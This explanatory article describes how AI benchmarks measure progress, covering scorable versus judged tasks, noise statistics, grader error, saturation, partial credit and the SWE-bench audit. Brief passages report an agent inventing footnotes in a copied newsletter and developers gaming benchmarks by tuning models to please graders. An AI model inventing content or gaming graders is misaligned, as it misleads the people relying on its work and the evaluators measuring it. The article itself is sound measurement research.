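# How AI evaluations detect progress on scorable tasks and on tasks that need judgement

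## What an evaluation of progress measures

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that an AI system attempts under fixed conditions, and a rule for scoring the results. Developers run evaluations before releasing a system, and outside researchers run them to estimate what systems can do and how quickly that is changing. An evaluation detects progress when a better system reliably scores higher. How reliably that happens depends a good deal on the kind of task.

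The system under test is usually a model or an agent. A model is a trained program, a very large collection of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, so that it can take an action, observe the result and choose what to do next. A benchmark is an evaluation that researchers reuse to compare systems. The grader turns an output into a score, and may be a program, a person or another AI model (a model grader).

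A coding benchmark might give an agent a function that returns the wrong date in leap years, along with a written report of the bug. The agent edits the code and decides when it is finished. The grader then runs unit tests, which are short programs that call code with a known input and check that the output is correct. Some of these tests failed before the repair and should pass after it. Others already passed, and they catch repairs that break something else. The agent never sees the tests, which makes it hard to write code that works only for the tested inputs. Each bug is graded as a pass or a fail, and the benchmark score is the share of bugs that the agent fixed.

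In a short-story evaluation, the model receives a prompt, perhaps for a thousand words about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work. Readers compare two stories without knowing which system wrote each, and pick the one they prefer. A system's score is the share of these comparisons it wins. Fixing the bug is a scorable task because a program can grade the result without anyone's opinion, while writing the story is a judged task because the grade is somebody's opinion of its quality.

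### How the grading works and what the work demands

A task needs judgement when it depends on choices for which no quick, clear feedback exists. This can be true even if a program computes the final score, because how a task is graded is separate from the kind of work it requires. Talk of "verifiable" and "unverifiable" work encourages the mistaken assumption that scorable tasks are mechanical and judged tasks need taste.

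| | Mostly routine work | Work that calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A program scores the result | Fixing a bug; hidden unit tests decide | Running a virtual trading account; its final value decides |
| People judge the result | Moving a finished article from a document to a website; the publisher decides whether it is usable | Writing a short story; readers decide |

The trading account example comes from *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. Software can read the account's value at any moment but cannot determine whether this morning's purchase was wise, since a foolish purchase often makes money for a while. Some tests of research skill have the same structure, in that a program scores the outcome of experiments the model had to choose itself.

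In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked AI agents to copy a finished newsletter from Google Docs to the group's publishing platforms. The writer describes this as two hours of tedious work. One agent copied the main text successfully but invented the footnotes. A person looked at the result and decided it was unusable, even though the task didn't require taste.

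Evaluators can to some extent choose how to grade a task without changing the work it requires. An engineer could write a script that compares the published page with the original, footnote by footnote, which would move the article to the top row of the table. Evaluators could also ignore the unit tests and ask experienced programmers whether they would accept the bug fix. So when models do worse on judged tasks, the work may be harder for them, or people may be noticing faults that a program would have missed.

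### Why some work is hard to check

"Hard to verify" is a loose label. *Benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is difficult to tell whether the work has met a clear goal. These are quite different problems with different remedies.

Sometimes checking is difficult only because it takes a lot of time or money. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that it can take longer to check every statement in an essay than to write the essay. Money helps, and so does preparation. Wei's examples of preparation are the answer key to a competition mathematics problem and thorough test cases for a coding problem. The hidden tests for the leap-year bug took someone hours to write, but each later check takes seconds.

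Other results are slow to arrive. Wei notes that anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it benefits the general population takes years. A document setting out a company's culture is hard to assess on the day it is written, and the note on automating alignment suggests that the document's effects might eventually show up in profit. Late results have limited use for measuring progress, because developers may have replaced the model that did the work several times by then.

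Waiting would not help with the short story, because two careful readers can hold different standards and disagree without either being mistaken. A larger panel gives a steadier average, but that average measures the story's appeal to that kind of panel.

Some assignments, such as "improve our research strategy", have no agreed goal, so someone has to decide what counts as an improvement before anyone can grade the answer. An evaluator can write the criteria into the instructions, but that does part of the agent's job, because much of the difficulty is working out what matters.

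*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a more difficult case, in which tasks lack clear criteria and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. A larger panel of graders would cancel out random errors, but if most graders make the same mistake, a larger panel makes the result more precise without making it correct.

Finally, a check can be dangerous. The most direct test of an untried drug is to give it to patients, but it may kill some of them. The note on automating alignment describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Laboratory proxies are safer, but they may not track what matters. The note's main concern is research on keeping very powerful AI systems under control, where no one can run the full experiment and learn from a failure.

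### What a useful test needs

To track progress over several generations of models, a test needs room for scores to rise, low noise (variation in scores that does not come from differences in capability), repeatability, relevance to the ability being measured, resistance to gaming and a manageable cost. Scorable tasks provide some of these properties with little extra effort, which explains much of their popularity.

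The clearest advantage of automatic scoring is that it can be repeated. A set of unit tests, stored with the software it needs, will normally give the same result on the same code next year, however many systems it grades. A panel of readers may judge the same text differently next year, because the panel will have new members or the same members will have read another year of AI prose. Automatic scoring also removes the noise that comes from graders changing their minds, but not the noise from the model, which may fix a given bug on one attempt and fail on the next. A benchmark therefore still needs enough tasks and attempts for a real difference to stand out.

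Automatic grading can be consistent and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If a broken task rejects correct repairs, it lowers the highest score that an honest system can reach, and if it accepts faulty ones, systems get credit for skill they lack.

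Programs are also cheaper than human graders. *Benchmarking real work* offers a rule of thumb that human grading over a task's whole life should take about as much effort as having a person do the task once as a baseline. If each grading takes 5% of that effort, the budget runs out after roughly 20 gradings, which is not many when each new model needs several attempts. The post adds that clear failures take little effort to grade and that most of the work goes into borderline cases. But an evaluation can be expensive even when grading is cheap. Epoch AI notes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that realistic AI research tasks need large amounts of computing hardware, however simple the final score is to read.

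Evaluators have to choose tasks that leave room for improvement. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best systems, and a benchmark that is easy to check can saturate quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research have become harder to measure as models improve.

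An evaluation also has to distinguish between poor attempts. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 post, gave one task, reproducing a piece of research, to 12 models spanning three years of development. When attempts were judged only as useful or useless, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Finer scoring revealed a predictable trend that had been visible years earlier. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a pass-or-fail check would have had nothing to grade, and anyone looking at them might have concluded that the task could not be checked at all. Partial credit, which scores how much of a task a system did right, can show improvement among such attempts.

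Scorable tasks are weakest on relevance. Benchmarks have to run automatically, quickly and often, which Epoch AI thinks restricts them to "clean" tasks with a definite end. The group compares this to looking for something under a streetlight because the light is better there. Its August 2026 survey of open questions adds that most benchmarking so far has covered narrow assignments such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports. One remedy is to list everything a job contains before measuring any of it. Epoch AI has drawn up such a list for AI research and development, so that when a score rises, readers can see which parts of the job have improved. A high score on leap-year bugs is good evidence about repairing well-described faults, but much weaker evidence about deciding which software to write.

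Hidden tests stop an agent from reading the answers, but a developer can still prepare a model for one particular style of question. Epoch AI discusses this as "benchmaxxing", where a developer pursues high benchmark scores while its models lag in the abilities that the benchmarks should reflect. Developers can also game judged tasks by training a model to please graders. A story may win comparisons because it has the features that hurried readers reward.

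### Training on what a program can check

The checks that grade a model can also train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each attempt and rewards the ones that pass.

For the leap-year bug, the model might write 16 different repairs. The program runs the tests on each and assigns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If 4 repairs pass, the average reward is 0.25. One common version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, which gives +0.75 for every passing repair and −0.25 for every failing one. Training then makes the steps that led to the passing repairs more likely and those that led to the failing repairs less likely, and repeats the process on thousands of other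 bugs. If all 16 repairs fail, or all 16 pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. Similarly, a benchmark shows no difference between systems if they all score 0% or all score 100%.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it. It helps if everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely follows quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei says virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have every property except the last, and that averaging many pass-or-fail results makes up for its absence. A good automatic benchmark is therefore very nearly a training environment already. In mathematics, programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, can easily check each step of a formal proof. *LLM’s Verification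 Problem* (2026) points out that an agent can also use such checks while it works, trying and testing until something passes.

The short story offers no comparable signal. Developers can reward a model for pleasing readers or a model grader, but that reward is slower or less trustworthy, and it is harder for them to tell whether a change helped. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report that credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics and describes it as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

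How much this mechanism explains is less certain than the word "law" implies. Wei supports the claim by observing that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But Wei also says that benchmarks without these properties would be hard to popularize, and if so, there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare them with. *Benchmarking real work* reports that models seem to do worse on manually graded tasks, but it describes the evidence as anecdotal. AI companies would also have had a commercial reason to put coding first, even if writing were as easy to verify as code. Epoch AI counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States at a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000.

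The larger disagreement is over how far training on scorable tasks improves everything else. Epoch AI treats this as an open question and allows that the loss may be small even on work that is harder to verify. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) is more confident. It argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work on fuzzier tasks but take longer, and that skills carry over from easily checked work. It also says sceptics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. This distinction matters for measurement whoever is right, because a single round of testing would show only the gap between two abilities and not how fast each is improving. A model can write poor stories and repair code very well while both abilities improve at the same rate.

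## When a change in score shows a change in capability

Computing a benchmark score is easier than knowing what it measures. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) compares a score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer. People trust that height as a measure of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. A benchmark needs a similar account of how capability produces a score. Even a very simple account is enough to work out when a higher score is good evidence of a better system.

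### The logistic curve

AI researchers have borrowed their standard account from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Applied to a whole benchmark, its simplest useful form is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the system's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. That scale might come from an index that combines many benchmarks, though whether capability has a true unit is a separate problem. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker systems score close to 0% and much stronger ones close to 100%, so the curve is S-shaped. The slope α controls how steeply the curve climbs in the middle.

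Differentiating the formula shows that the score rises with capability at a rate of α·s(1 − s), where s is the score as a fraction. With α = 0.1, one extra point of capability adds about 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50%, but less than half a percentage point to a score of 95%.

Noise changes along the curve as well. If a system passes each of n tasks with probability s, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the chance variation, is √(s(1 − s)/n). This also shrinks towards the ends, because a system that passes nearly everything has little room to vary. But the steepness shrinks faster than the noise. Dividing one by the other gives the sensitivity of the test:

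sensitivity = α√(n·s(1 − s))

Since s(1 − s) equals ¼ − (s − ½)², sensitivity is greatest at a score of 50% and falls equally on both sides.

The table compares an old model with a new one that is 5 points more capable, for four starting scores on a benchmark of 500 tasks with α = 0.1. The fourth column is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which combines the noise in both.

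| Old score | New score | Gain (percentage points) | Standard error of the difference | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce in roughly one comparison in twenty. The same improvement in capability clearly exceeds this threshold on a benchmark where models score around 50%, but falls short of it where they score around 95%. Getting equally strong evidence at 95% would take about 3,300 tasks instead of 500.

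Real benchmarks depart from this curve. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing. Broken tasks, like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, can keep the highest achievable score well below 100%. The formula also treats capability as a single number, although a model may improve at geometry and not at algebra. The formula is still a good guide to where a test will be informative, and it explains why a gain of two percentage points can reflect very different gains in capability on two leaderboards.

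### Reducing noise without adding tasks

The standard errors in the table cover two sources of variation, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and data noise because the evaluator could have picked different, equally good questions. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models would repeat every answer exactly, a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

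Running each question several times reduces prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the benefit for a test whose questions range evenly from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest is data noise.

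Comparing two models question by question reduces the data noise. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so an unusually difficult set lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Wang calculates the effect of pairing for HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems. If the evaluator compares only overall scores, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

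Wang also compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. One run stayed ahead of the other throughout training, but the gap was indistinguishable from chance in an unpaired analysis. A paired analysis of the same runs and tasks put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each question's result over five successive saved copies of the models raised it to 3.5. The worked example above uses the unpaired formula, so an evaluator using these methods could detect somewhat smaller gains than it implies.

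Evaluators can also underestimate noise. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large on one such test, DROP. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reanalysed a public leaderboard of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

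### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the grader has been perfect. Unit tests are sometimes close to that ideal, but a person or a model grading an essay is not. Suppose a grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, passing one bad answer in five and failing one good answer in five. A system that truly succeeds at a rate s then receives an average score of

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

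The extra 0.2 is the same for every system, so it cancels in any comparison, but the factor of 0.6 shrinks every true difference to 0.6 of its size. In the worked example, the rise from 50% to 62.2% now appears as a rise from 50% to 57.3%, which is 2.3 standard errors instead of 3.9. The evaluator needs about 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many tasks to recover the lost sensitivity.

An unreliable grader does much more damage when models already score near the ceiling. A true rise from 95% to 96.9% appears as a rise from 77% to 78.1%. The gain shrinks, and the noise more than doubles because grading errors move the scores towards the middle of the range, where chance variation is largest. The gain is now only 0.4 standard errors, and the evaluator would need about 12 times as many tasks to make up for the grader's errors.

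A grader may make one of the two kinds of mistake more often than the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write q₁ for the probability that a model grader passes a correct answer and q₀ for the probability that it fails an incorrect one. A system with true score s then has an expected score of (q₀ + q₁ − 1)s + (1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, changes in the true score are again multiplied by 0.6, but this lenient grader overrates every system whose true score is below 75% and underrates every system above it.

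An evaluator who knows the error rates can recover the true score by subtracting (1 − q₀) from the observed score and dividing the result by (q₀ + q₁ − 1). Lee and colleagues estimate the rates by having people grade a sample of the same answers. They treat the human grades as correct and do not account for disagreement among reviewers. In one of their examples, about 200 human-graded answers are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The correction makes the score right on average, but it does not make real changes easier to detect, because dividing by a number below 1, such as 0.6, enlarges the noise along with the signal.

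All this assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. A grader that favours long answers violates this assumption. It might give a wordy new model 4 undeserved percentage points. On 500 tasks, the standard error is about 3 points, so the gain would attract little notice. On 50,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and the same false gain is more than 12 standard errors. Adding tasks averages out random mistakes but not a constant bias, so it makes an evaluator more confident that the false gain is real.

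Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two model graders to mark answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with a known answer key. Fiedler rated each grader on a scale where 1 is a perfect grader and 0 is one that guesses. On biology, one grader reached 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them, a comparison in biology favoured the weaker model with high apparent confidence. Evaluators who use this correction therefore have to check the grader against people separately for each model, which removes much of the saving from using model graders.

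The choice of grader can affect a score even when no single grader is obviously at fault. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for about 44% of the variance in the estimated score, while the wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's two main grading applications, the usual standard errors, which ignore such choices, were 53% to 70% too small. Using more graders would reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader, but grading more responses would not. Messing projects that using three graders and three versions of the instructions would halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of using one of each.

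These results partly explain the difficulty with judged tasks described in the previous section. If scores rise more slowly on essays than on code, models may be improving more slowly at essays, but the grader could equally be understating real gains. An evaluator cannot tell which without measuring the grader.

### Where to put the questions

The logistic curve also applies to single questions, each with its own difficulty and slope. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to calculate how much information a question gives about a model's capability. This Fisher information is α²·p(1 − p), where α is the question's slope and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. It peaks at α²/4, when the question's difficulty matches the model's capability. The information from different questions adds up, and the standard error of the capability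 estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

A test author limited to 500 questions therefore has to choose how widely to spread their difficulty. Putting them all at one difficulty makes the test very precise for models near that level and nearly useless for models far above it. Spreading them out makes the test useful over a wider range but less precise at any one point. Suppose every question has a slope of 0.1. One author places all 500 at a difficulty of 100, and another places 100 each at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. The estimate of a model's capability then has the following standard error, in points on the capability scale.

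| True capability of the model | All questions at 100 | Questions spread from 60 to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 130 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The concentrated test is better for choosing between two models that are both near 100 today, but the spread test is better for following progress over several years because it can still measure a model that has moved 50 points up the scale. Concentrating the questions around one difficulty helps only when they have steep slopes. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that BoolQ and HellaSwag, two older language benchmarks whose questions are all of similar difficulty, provide little information at any level of ability.

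Hofmann and colleagues avoid this trade-off by adapting the test to each model. After every answer, their method updates its estimate of the model's capability and picks the most informative remaining question, as some computerised school exams do. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, this gave steadier and more valid results than random selection, with fifty times fewer questions. But the method can only choose among existing questions, so it doesn't help when even a benchmark's hardest questions have become easy.

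Spreading a benchmark's questions over a range of difficulty can also leave gaps. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks and placed each benchmark's questions on a scale from easiest to hardest. Eight of the benchmarks had a gap between questions that covered at least a tenth of the scale. If a model improves only on problems whose difficulty falls inside such a gap, its score may not change. Sun and colleagues prove that repeating the test any number of times cannot fix this.

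Small benchmarks are the most likely to have large gaps in difficulty between their questions. In the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition that developers often use to follow training, the five largest gaps together cover about half the scale. HumanEval has a large gap too, despite its 164 problems. How much these gaps matter depends on whether models improve in narrow bands of difficulty. The simple logistic curve implies that they don't, because a rise in C makes every question easier. Sun and colleagues show that a gap could hide progress, but not how often one has.

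### Signal and noise in existing benchmarks

The theory predicts that a good benchmark will separate models' scores by more than those scores fluctuate. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested a version of this on 465 language models and 30 benchmarks. They define signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. They define noise as the standard deviation of scores across the last few copies of a model saved during training, which should be almost equally good, again divided by the average. Dividing signal by noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio.

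Developers often try several sets of training data on small models and use the winner to train a large one. This works only if the small models come out in the same order as the large ones would. Heineman and colleagues tested whether a benchmark's ratio of signal to noise predicts this agreement. Using small models trained on 25 collections of text, they counted how often the collection that produced the better of two small models also produced the better of two larger ones. The ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in agreement across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

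More questions did not always help. A selection of only 16 of MMLU's many subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full set and ranked the models more reliably. Poor questions may be part of the reason. Of the 20 subjects in which an earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. A larger n is better according to the formula for sensitivity, but only if the added questions are as good as the old ones.

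Changing the scoring rule had a larger effect. The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the text of the right answer, instead of checking whether it produced that answer. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6. Small models now predicted the order of the larger ones 90% of the time, up from 51%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The small models could solve almost none of the problems, so their pass-or-fail scores were all near zero, even though some models were closer to the answers than others.

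A benchmark can have a high ratio without measuring the right thing. For example, a test that rewarded long answers could separate models very consistently. The study also covers only noise that arises during training, in models that are small by current standards. Its preferred scoring rule needs a known correct answer, and a short story or a research plan has no single correct text.

### Saturation

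As models improve, their scores on any fixed benchmark rise until they level off near the top. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far from that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant. A stagnant benchmark may start to separate models again after a technical advance.

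Their index of saturation is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers applied it to 60 text benchmarks and counted a value of 0.7 or more as high. By that standard, 29 were saturated, including 14 with a value of at least 0.9.

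This count depends heavily on how the index treats benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22. If the top score on such a test is 95% and the fifth is 92%, the index is 0.85, which is high. With the full 500 questions in the formula, it would be 0.02. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions across their data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands, although most moved only to a neighbouring band. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can be high on a benchmark that no model does well on. The study is safer to use for comparing benchmarks than for the claim that half of them are worn out.

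The researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to see which correlated with saturation. Age and number of questions did so most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two best predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap between models.

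Several features that benchmark authors rely on for protection had no clear effect:

- **Private questions.** Benchmarks that kept their questions secret were about as saturated as public ones, but only 4 of the 60 did so, too few to rule out a benefit.
- **Open-ended answers.** The 31 benchmarks that ask for a free response did no better than the 28 that offer a fixed set of answers.
- **Templates.** Benchmarks that generate questions from a template did not differ reliably from those that do not.
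- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. This comparison is also uncertain, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's age matters because developers keep optimising for the same fixed target. Their data would also fit a simpler explanation, that models become more capable in general and so approach the maximum score on any test of fixed difficulty. In that case saturation is a sign of real progress, and the researchers accept that a valid benchmark may saturate because models have mastered the task. Their result on open-ended answers has limited relevance to judged tasks, because a free response can still be a number or a program that software checks, and they say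 that their estimates of noise do not carry over to scores based on a grader's opinion.

### Pass or fail, and partial credit

Long tasks are expensive to run, so benchmarks made of them tend to be small. Even a few very hard tasks can provide strong evidence, since nobody solves them by luck, and Wang agrees that one solved open problem in mathematics would be convincing on its own. But Wang points out that most attempts at such problems fail and provide almost no information, and that once models begin to succeed now and then, the usual statistics apply again. Partial credit gets more information from each attempt than a pass-or-fail grade, which gives a single yes or no after hours of work.

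The scoring rule can also change how progress looks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the grader accepts only a completely correct answer. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement at each step therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

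*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed that some jumps might be real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review of research on the inner workings of models, agrees that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps, but it also cites several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous measures during a single training run. A sudden rise in a pass rate is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, though one may have occurred.

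The 12-model experiment from the previous section tested for the same effect in a research task. Its author asked each model to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety, in which a small image classifier has to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They choose their moves with a search program that plays out many possible continuations of the game. The author listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

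Almost every attempt failed to produce a working reproduction until GPT-5, and all three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years before the pass/fail result changed. GPT-3.5 could define the image classifier but not train it properly on so few pixels. GPT-4o filled the hard parts with placeholders or got the search wrong. o1 built a working search and debate in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but contained small errors.

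These results come from one task, graded against one author's checklist of 14 requirements. With only three attempts per model, the results for any single model are noisy. A different author might have written eight requirements or thirty, and the curve would have climbed at a different rate. The task was also a published experiment with a known correct result, and it consisted mostly of coding. The author suggests that models may be improving in the same hidden way at proposing research ideas, but the experiment did not test that, and nobody can write such a checklist in advance for an idea that no one has had yet.

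Newer benchmarks for long tasks give partial credit for similar reasons. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) divides tasks that take an agent about an hour and a half into subtasks that a program can check. It tested 17 models, and many of their runs made real progress without finishing the task. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) uses the share of criteria met as its main score because this separates models that complete most of an assignment from models that fail outright.

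Partial credit can understate a serious error. In the 12-model experiment, one of the small errors was a missing minus sign on the dishonest player's turns. It turned the contest into a game in which both players cooperated, which defeated the purpose of the experiment. A checklist may deduct only one mark in 14 for a mistake like that. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) compared checklist results with official pass-or-fail results for 4,455 attempts by agents. An attempt passed the checklist if it met every item, excluding the one that recorded the official result. The two results agreed only 66% of the time.

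Partial credit can also make strong systems look more alike. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the strong agents earned between 41% and 54% of the available partial credit but finished only 8% to 20% of the tasks. The two ranges are about equally wide in percentage points, but the best agent finished two and a half times as many tasks as the weakest while earning only about 1.3 times as much partial credit. Most of these agents could do the easier parts of a task, but the best ones reached the end more often. For agents at this level, the completion rate is closer to what an employer would care about, though it would have been zero for all the models of a few years earlier.

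## The record of automatically scored coding tests

Two measures of coding ability have unusually long public records. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, counts how many real software problems a system can fix. The time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025, is the estimated length, in human working time, of software tasks that a system fails half the time. Programs do almost all the grading for both, so their records are a good test of how well automatic scoring tracks progress over several generations of models.

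### From a bug report to a hidden test

In open-source software projects, users describe problems in public "issues", and programmers propose changes to the code in "pull requests", often with new unit tests. SWE-bench consists of paired issues and pull requests from 12 Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The system being tested receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair. The grader then applies the system's change and runs the same two kinds of hidden test as in the leap-year example. The system gets credit for the task only if it passes every test.

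This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, because programmers had already written the problems, solutions and tests for their own purposes. But they wrote the tests to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions. Some tests in the first version of SWE-bench required details that the issue never mentioned. Others could fail because the grader ran on Windows instead of Linux. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

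Scores rose quickly. *SWE-bench Pro Explained*, a blog post by the software vendor CodingFleet, gives scores of 1.7% for GPT-4 on the original benchmark and 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Verified tasks. By February 2026 the best Verified score was 80.9%. The change in tasks explains little of the rise. Even if the engineers had removed only tasks that GPT-4 failed, it would still have scored below 10% on the remaining 500.

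### Why 81% was close to the ceiling

Progress then slowed. The best score rose only six percentage points in six months, from 74.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

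The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task, from the Python code checker pylint, requires diagrams that include type information. The original programmer put part of the fix in a new function called get_annotation, which the tests load by name. A system that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. For example, a pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

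About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no honest system could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so a model that scored 81% would have solved nearly every task it had a fair chance of solving. The true maximum may be somewhat higher, since some of the faulty tasks are extremely difficult but not impossible. The audit also left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that are too easy to pass.

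OpenAI's engineers also found that answers had leaked into the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has hidden tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, a detail from the project's published release notes. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 tasks without remembering anything, but together they make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

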